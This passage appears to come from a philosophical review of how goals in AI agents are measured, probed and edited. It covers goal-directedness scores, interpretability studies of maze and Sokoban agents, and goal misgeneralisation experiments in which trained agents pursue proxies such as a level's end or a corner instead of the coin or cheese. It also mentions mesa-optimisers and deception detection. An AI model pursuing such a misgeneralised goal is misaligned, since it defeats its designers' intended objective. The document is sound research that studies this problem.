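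To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on separate parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block, and then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, all since surpassed by newer ones. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to decide which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

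The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt, but encouragement did not bring it up to its estimated ability. The Gemini models generally did better when somebody led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so long conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall.

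This helps with one confusion, but the measure starts from a goal the experimenter supplies. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring blocks repeatedly. A low score could then mean that the model pursues the stated goal weakly or that it pursues a different goal strongly.

A newer experiment shows how hard it can be to identify the other goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. When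 two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The model may have a weak goal of getting keys, it may treat a key as something that might be useful, or it may have a habit left over from descriptions of games in which keys matter. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine the model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

### The mouse without cheese

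In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their cases are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering can't be distinguished from searching, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent counts as directed towards anything beyond its influence. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this conclusion by giving every policy in this grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so a mouse that scores 0 is as directed towards cheese as a mouse in that grid can be. But a score in bits means the same in every grid, and 0 bits means no evidence that the mouse is directed towards cheese. A drawback of the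 measure is that it also gives 0 to a hungry mouse that searches every corner, although most of us would say that mouse was looking for cheese.

A stone that "craves" cheese gets 0 for the same reason, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept. They are less sure about a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. They think the answer depends on how we model the case, since the mouse does make choices, and these lead through different states. If every policy has the same result, the goal of ending up in the black hole predicts nothing, and the score is 0 however we draw the causal graph. But if goals can also be about the route, a mouse that always turns left can get a full score for wanting to go left. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the score depends on which variables the observer chooses. Separating ability from willingness, as Everitt and colleagues do, doesn't deal with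 the stone and the black hole if taken literally, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might. Full use of the agent's abilities achieves no more than chance in either case, so the formula divides by zero.

Their objection about the grain of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it settle for owning the cheese and eating it tomorrow? We can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse still comes. But we can always add another condition to a goal, and no list of experiments covers every condition. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they say that the score depends on how finely we divide up outcomes.

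The measure can't yet handle two mice competing for the same cheese, because its causal graphs can't contain loops and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory provides ways to break the loops, but they require further assumptions about the mice, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. We could hold one mouse's habits fixed and score the other against them, but the score would become unreliable as soon as the first mouse changed its habits, as competitors tend to do.

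Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, not a property of the system alone. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, though they don't object to using the measures as rough tools. The premise is right, but it doesn't make the scores subjective. Two observers who choose the same goal, variables and environment will calculate the same score, just as two people who use the same frame of reference will agree about a train's speed. The comparison fails in one respect, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has a rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for food.

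### When two goals predict equally well

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that an animal probably wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we know neither its beliefs nor its goals, and changing the prompt may alter what it believes or only make it play a role. Many combinations of beliefs and goals can therefore explain the same behaviour.

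Smith and colleagues suspect that there is sometimes no truth about which combination is correct. Suppose someone gets to work without their keycard and believes that it is at home. We could also describe them as believing that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several of these descriptions may fit everything they would say and do, and there may be no deeper fact about which one they believe. The same seems to apply to how specific the mouse's goal is. If the mouse has never met cream cheese, and nothing about it determines how it would react, then "cheese" and "cheese, but not cream cheese" may be equally good descriptions of what it wants.

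A strong realist would say that the mouse wants one or the other and that we can't find out which. Dennett thinks there is objectively no fact of the matter in such cases, and that two rival interpretations can both describe real patterns in the same behaviour. He expects serious ties between interpretations to be rare in complicated systems. The control unit of a thermostat could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature. If we give it the ability to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes very hard to find anything else it could be doing, so only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

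Testing is still necessary. Before somebody moved the coin, "wants the coin" and "wants the right-hand end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well only because nobody had run a test that could separate them. The philosophical dispute is about descriptions that no episode can separate. For example, an agent that wants the right-hand end behaves just like one that wants the coin and will believe, whatever it sees, that the coin is in cell 5.

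The realist's best argument here comes from repair. If the second agent really does search for a route to a coin and stores a fixed assumption about where coins are, an engineer can delete the assumption and get an agent that collects coins. An agent that stores cell 5 as its target has no such assumption to delete. Someone who agrees with Dennett could reply that the repaired agent is a new system, whose behaviour is no evidence about the old one, but it would be better to accept the difference and require a goal to predict how an agent responds to changes in its parameters as well as in its surroundings. Goals would still be descriptions that predict, but we could no longer choose between them by watching the agent from outside. For an agent that only follows a list of moves, even this test would give us no reason to favour the coin over the right-hand end, and there seems to be no fact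 of the matter about which is its goal.

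## Goals represented inside the system

To correct an agent's false assumption about coins, an engineer has to find it in the agent's parameters or its *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it runs. The agent's goal may be stored there too. On this view, an agent's objective is whatever internal state encodes an outcome and steers action towards it. If a corridor agent stores "cell 5" and plans a route there, its objective is to reach the right-hand end, even if a wall always stops it. An agent that follows a list of moves has no objective, even if assuming a goal would predict those moves well.

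*AI Wellbeing* (2025) arranges theories of desire by how much internal structure they require. Robert Stalnaker's theory requires little, since it defines wanting something as just a tendency to do what would achieve it if one's beliefs were true. Representational theories also require an internal state with the right content, so they can distinguish agents that behave identically, but only if somebody can find the state.

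### What would count as finding a goal

A state with the right content may not be a goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) gives the example of a system that represents a war, either because it believes one has started or because it wants to start one. The paper describes two kinds of principle for deciding what a state represents. *Information* principles are based on what the state correlates with, and *use* principles on what it makes the system do. Use matters more for goals, because an agent can have a goal that nobody has ever achieved, which leaves nothing for the state to correlate with.

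*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. Accuracy doesn't carry over to goals, since a goal isn't mistaken just because the world doesn't match it yet. The other requirements suggest three tests for a represented objective:

- An observer can decode the outcome from the state.
- Changing the state to encode another outcome makes the agent pursue that outcome instead.
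- The state plays the same role in new situations, for example by guiding the agent along a new route when somebody moves the walls.

Chalmers discusses an edit to a language model that shows why the test in new situations matters. Researchers changed the model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected several answers, but it didn't give the model a belief it could use in every context. A goal could likewise affect a model's behaviour in some contexts and not in others.

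### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers decode activations with *probes*, small classifiers that they train to recognise some property. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe predicts

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Training the probe sets W and b, and g turns the result into a label or a probability.

Suppose an agent in a corridor has one activation equal to its own cell number and another equal to the coin's cell number, but goes right whatever their values are. We can use a probe to read the coin's position perfectly, yet if we change the coin activation from 1 to 5, the agent still goes right.

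Real networks also encode properties that are irrelevant to their task, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in experiments with artificial data. Smaller networks did so less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, adds that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing.

Goals are especially hard to probe for. To train a probe for the position of a piece on a board, researchers label each example with the true position. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to do the same for goals without independent information about the system's goals. In practice, researchers often probe for the location of something they expect the system to seek, but a system could represent that location in order to avoid it.

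Interventions provide better evidence. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that a probe could decode the colour of the tile on each square. When they altered the activations to encode a white tile instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

But interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that an edit can push activations into combinations that never occur naturally, which may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The network may then behave as the researchers expected even if their explanation of how it normally works is wrong. Copying values from a real run doesn't fully prevent this, because values that normally vary together may no longer match.

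### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

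About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues saw that high values in 11 of these channels followed the cheese. They replaced the values in those 11 with values from another maze, then checked the network's most probable move at squares where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the network's choices mainly, though not entirely, by carrying information about the cheese's location.

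Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation out of 32,768, and the network often moved to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of each move on the direct route to a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square raised the average further, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

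These edits redirected the network, but they may have changed its belief about where the cheese was rather than its goal. To show that a state encodes the goal, researchers would need an edit that leaves every encoded location unchanged and makes the network seek something other than cheese. Mini and colleagues also identified circuits only for going to the cheese, so the network's tendency to go to the corner could still be a habit.

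A follow-up post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent with several objects to collect. Strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and moved towards zero as the agent collected the objects. These activations seem closer to a goal because they track what the agent still has to do, but they could also record what is still in the maze.

### Plans for pushing boxes

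Better evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of an 8 × 8 board, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than probes that used the raw board, so the agent had probably computed much of this information itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps to give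 it time to compute. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They edited its activations to encode that it would never use the squares on the short route and would set off along the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels. Random edits of about the same size had the same effect in around 30% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels, presumably because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough.

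Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's channels store future moves, and the connections between these channels extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

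Every edit that Bush and colleagues counted as a success changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but the agent still solved the level. The network seems organised around the targets, since half of its search starts from them. But neither study isolated a separate state that encodes "boxes on targets". The goal may lie in the connections that start routes at the targets, rather than in an activation that an engineer could overwrite. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to represent its criterion explicitly, so on a strict reading an agent could plan without being a mesa-optimiser.

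### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar states in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that kept picking up useless keys. In their main task, the model saw a text map of the whole grid, with its own position and the goal marked, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. All of the model's moves followed a shortest route on open floors, but only about two-thirds did in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply heading for a particular corner.

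The researchers then probed the model's activations just before it reasoned about its next move. A two-layer probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear probe identified less than 40%. The probe usually recognised the goal square but also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. In the setting where they compared accuracy before and after the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

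If the model has a poor map, some of its mistakes could be sensible moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest. The decoded map was therefore often worse than whatever the model was using, and some of the model's mistakes may have been right on the decoded map only by chance.

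Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its later predictions couldn't depend on its earlier ones. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using those from before. But it predicted longer sequences better from the activations before reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, though that is easy to beat because routes often repeat the same move. Reasoning seems to turn a rough plan into a definite choice of the next move.

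The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it when done where the model was processing the grid or just before it answered, but this is close to giving the model the other grid or the other answer.

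The study therefore shows that the model has information about where the goal square is and what it will do next, but does not identify a state that makes that square the model's goal. The probes might find the square just as easily if the prompt told the model to avoid it. Comparing the model's activations under the two instructions would be useful.

### Perfect play with eight elements

Researchers who can't find a goal in a large network may have looked in the wrong place. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses systems small enough for every part to be inspected. Animats are simulated creatures, and these have at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting sideways, and the animat must catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide.

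In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) started with animats whose networks had no connections and evolved them for 60,000 generations. The animats that played best were the most likely to reproduce, with random mutations. In 13 of 50 runs, they evolved to play perfectly, some with only two hidden elements. Because there is a gap between the sensors, only the wide block can set off both at once. An animat can do much of the task by moving away when both sensors are on and otherwise following the block, as long as it remembers enough to tell which way the block is drifting.

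"It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes a perfect animat's behaviour exactly. To ask whether anything inside the animat corresponds to this description, Albantakis discusses a measure of representation:

R = H(E : M | S)

R is the number of bits that the internal states M share with features of the environment E, beyond what the sensors S already provide. If a hidden element recorded which of two equally likely directions a block was drifting in, and the sensors gave no clue, R would be 1 bit. A camera scores 0 because it only copies its input. Even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar game.

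*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), which proposed the measure, found that R rises as animats become fitter, so representing the environment seems to help. But R measures information about changing features of the environment, such as a block's size and direction. A goal that stayed the same in every trial would share no information with these features, so a low R can't show that an animat has no goal. Better evidence that it has none is that we can describe what each element does without mentioning a target.

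Albantakis also argues that a system can have goals of its own only if it has the right causal structure. According to integrated information theory, only a network whose parts constrain one another through feedback can be an entity in its own right, for which a goal could mean something. Evolution favoured such networks in a harder game that needed more memory. But of the 13 strains that played the simple game perfectly, six had feedback connections and the others passed signals only forwards, and knowing that a network has feedback doesn't tell us which outcome it pursues.

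The animats therefore support the narrower conclusion that perfect performance doesn't require a represented goal. Someone who thinks objectives must be represented can accept this and say that these animats have no objective, only the function that selection gave them.

### Comparing an internal goal with the training objective

Researchers who find an internal objective will want to know whether it matches the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* calls a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if it optimises for the training objective in new environments as well as in training. One objection is that the two objectives apply to different things, so there is no "gap" between them to measure. Training scores whole agents, and in the corridor an agent that walks straight to the coin gets 0.9. The agent's internal objective scores plans, such as "right, right",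 or places on its internal map.

The best reply is to translate both into scores for the same thing. Training scores an agent by the episodes it produces, so we already have a score R(ξ) for each episode ξ. Let T(ξ) be the description of that episode on the agent's internal map, and let U be the agent's score for such descriptions. We can then ask whether

R(ξ) and U(T(ξ))

rank episodes in the same order.

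Suppose an agent stores cell 5 as its target and T records only the cell where the episode ends. T then gives the same description to ending in cell 5 with a coin and ending there without one, so U has to score them equally, although R does not. No target on this map could match the coin reward everywhere. The agent would need a map that includes coins before it could have the intended goal.

The reply has a drawback, because the result depends on the translation T. If we could choose any translation we liked, we could make very different objectives agree, just as we could make a warm stone compute AND by choosing the right labels. We have to base T on how the agent's sensors and movements connect its map to the corridor, and even then more than one choice may be reasonable. One example is the agent that looks for a route to the coin but always assumes that the coin is in cell 5. We could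 take "coin" on its map to stand for the real coin, in which case the agent has the right objective and a false belief, or for whatever is in cell 5, in which case it has a true belief and the wrong objective.

Some training objectives, such as next-word prediction, score the probabilities a model gives to words rather than outcomes in the world. To compare such an objective with a goal about the world, we have to ask which outputs each would favour, and the answer may differ between sets of prompts.

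### What an internal target stands for

The two readings of "coin" raise a more serious objection. If what an internal state represents depends on its surroundings or history, we can't identify a goal just by looking inside the agent. We would also have to examine the environment and the learning history, which the represented objective was supposed to replace.

Chalmers considers a version of this objection that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On Earth, "water" refers to H₂O. On a planet where a different liquid looks just like water, somebody with the same internal structure as a person on Earth would use the word for that liquid. Similarly, the museum robot and the warehouse robot have identical parameters, but one robot's target might stand for a coin and the other's for a button.

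One sensible reply is to include facts about the environment when we interpret a system, but this concedes the objection. Chalmers also argues that mental states have both content that depends on the system's surroundings and *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. We can often approximate narrow content with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For both robots, the description might be "the thing that gives this camera reading". This is enough to predict where each robot will go if they swap places, and to find the state an engineer would have to change to redirect it.

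Narrow content seems to be the best reply, although it gives up part of the original view. Examining and editing an agent's internal states may show that it has a target rather than a list of moves, and which differences between objects would change its course. We still need to look outside the agent to say that the target is a coin. Mini and colleagues could call their channels "cheese-tracking" only because they knew what was in the mazes. An engineer can predict the museum robot's next step without knowing whether it is really after coins, though the museum's staff may care about the answer.

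## Maze and game agents whose training left the goal open

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, the video game behind the corridor example. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and touching it ends the level. A program generates widely varied levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few sequences of moves. In the training levels, though, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

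When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They saw the same behaviour in ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

### Competent at the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would have a different problem, a failure of capability. To tell the two apart, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

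p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R. The second is that it is a "device" that follows some fixed policy d without aiming at anything. Each η gives the probabilities before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the second does.

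Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a small grid. One policy kept going to the place where the goal used to be. The natural logarithm of its path's probability was about −14 when it was modelled as an agent and −30 when it was modelled as a device, so it counted as an agent with the wrong goal. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else. Its logarithms were about −72 as an agent and −69 as a device, so it counted as a device. In a large game the sums are too hard to compute, and the researchers admit that it is difficult to choose sensible values for η. They also say that an agent can misgeneralise its goal without containing a mesa-optimiser. In their definition, as for Dennett, a goal is a description that predicts behaviour.

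They tested which description best predicts the agent's behaviour. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit what it had done, so they built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. It reached that wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

The training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the system that estimates how much reward will follow from each state and so guides changes to the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the agent walked through the wall, it left the states with the highest estimates. The critic's estimates therefore suggest that the agent's goal was the wall, while its movement suggests that the goal was to go right, and neither suggests that it was the coin.

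### How often the goals have to come apart

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. The reward function stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the change in the environment.

But the 2% figure doesn't hold in general. In another of their experiments, an agent had to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a reliable indicator of the cheese's exact position.

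Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the agent's reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible average return the agent may be when training stops. With returns between 0 and 1, they prove that if α ≤ ε, training may stop at some policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. If the coin is moved in only one corridor episode out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it could be following such a policy. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is.

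In their experiments it happened often. A mouse learned to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze, and under ordinary training it kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% of levels with the two apart was enough. A third game rewarded the mouse for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Agents that had trained where keys were scarce went on collecting them where keys were plentiful, and again it took about 10% of levels to prevent this. (In the original version of this game, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.)

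Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by choosing training levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 5 and 0.9 when it is in cell 1. A program that searches for high-regret levels would keep putting the coin in cell 1 until the agent learned to check where it was. The strongest version of the method, which was given the best possible return in each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A version that estimated the best return did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that designers can produce those levels, so the method would not help designers who could not imagine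 the coin anywhere but at the end.

### Why the corner comes before the cheese

None of this explains why agents picked the corner when the cheese would have earned just as much reward. The usual answer is *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to find some equally successful solutions more easily than others. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that training favours the simplest goal that works. A simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. A reader replied that what the network learns first might matter more.

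Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found evidence for both ideas. They trained a mouse in an open grid of 11 × 11 cells. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere, so the best policy was clearly to go to the cheese. Most agents nevertheless got there in stages:

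1. They moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. They headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on a shortest route there.
3. They went straight to the cheese.

Each change was fairly sudden, and with each one a measure of the policy's complexity rose, from an average of 28 to 126 and then 329. The theory behind the experiment describes an idealised learner that weighs complexity λ against regret G. After n episodes, it favours a simple policy over a better but more complex one as long as

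λ_complex − λ_simple > (n / ln n) × (G_simple − G_complex)

If two policies differ by 200 in complexity and by 0.1 in regret, the learner switches to the better one after about 20,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out exactly how this learner relates to ordinary training, so engineers can't use the formula to predict when a real agent will change. But the stages did appear, so an agent's goal depends on when training stops. An engineer who stopped in the second stage would have an agent that seeks the corner, although further training with the same reward and environment would produce one that seeks cheese. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98, detours reduce the return less, and agents skipped the second stage.

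What counts as simple depends on how the agent receives its observations, which can be hard for people to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the line vanished about half the time when the game shrank its pictures for the agent, while the gem vanished about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents.

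The preference for the gem appeared again, but it wasn't quite a preference for yellow. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line from either the red or the green grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a plain black background and made agents choose between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained in. Of another 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

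This is a difficulty for any account that infers an agent's goal from its task or kind of environment, because all these agents had the same task, reward, training method and type of maze. Predicting which line an agent would choose would have required testing that particular agent or looking inside it.

### One goal after another

Engineers often train an agent on one task and then on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the lasting effects of the first task. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue.

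Twelve agents each learned to reach one of the 12 possible objects. Brown and Young then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which gave 96 agents with two training stages of 3 million steps each. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair.

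Nothing in training had rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between such pairs. An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent was noisily rational, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under this rule, an agent that picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, should pick A over C nine times in ten. When scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs were used to predict the rest, they identified the object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of cases, leaving out near ties. The agents therefore had orderly preferences among things they had never seen together, and in some cases had never seen at all. This doesn't show that an agent compares objects by an internal score, because a network that simply reacts more strongly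 to crosses than to rings would produce the same order.

On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But two agents trained on the same kind of task generalised differently. The agent trained to reach a red cross went for crosses rather than red things, while the one trained to reach a red diamond went for red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

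Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted. An agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Both agents had the same final task in the same kind of maze, so neither the task nor the maze can explain the difference. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so nothing in it trained the agent to stop pursuing them. On the "modern history" view, which bases a trait's function on recent selection, the preference for diamonds may no longer have a function, but predicting where the agent will go still requires knowing about it.

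When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

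### Predicting preferences from the training record

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the objects it trained on. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten *latent variables*, as many as there are colours and shapes, and works like this:

1. **Value the objects.** An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten variables. S is a table, the same for every agent, of how readily agents learn each feature and how far learning one affects the others.
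2. **Simulate the first stage.** The agent can go for the goal object or do nothing, and it goes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v). The simulation adjusts w in small steps to raise p + τh(p). The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
3. **Simulate the second stage**, starting from the w that the first stage left behind.
4. **Predict the choices.** In a maze with objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.

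They chose S, τ and a common starting value for w, 57 numbers in all, to bring the predictions for all 298 agents as close as possible to what the agents did.

Without a distractor, a simulated stage ends when the goal object's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so this is about 1.43. If the goal g starts with a value of v_g, the value of any object or feature φ′ changes by

(1.43 − v_g) × k(φ′, g) / k(g, g)

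where k(a, b) = a · SSᵀb measures how similar a and b are to the network.

We can use the fitted numbers to follow an agent that trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Red starts at −1.11 and diamond at −0.65, so the red diamond starts at −1.76 and has to gain 3.19. Red gains 1.78 of this and diamond 1.41, while cross falls by 0.44 as a side effect. Because red already has a high value when the second stage begins, the red cross starts that stage at −0.04 and has to gain only 1.47. Cross gains 0.99 of this, compared with the 1.90 it would have gained if the agent had trained on the red cross first.

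| Feature | Before training | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | −0.75 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 | 0.28 | 1.30 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the agent that began with the red diamond will reach the diamond first 32% of the time and the cross first 21%. For the agent with the stages reversed, it predicts 17% for the diamond and 45% for the cross. Each agent favours the shape it learned first because, by the second stage, it already relied heavily on the colour red. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

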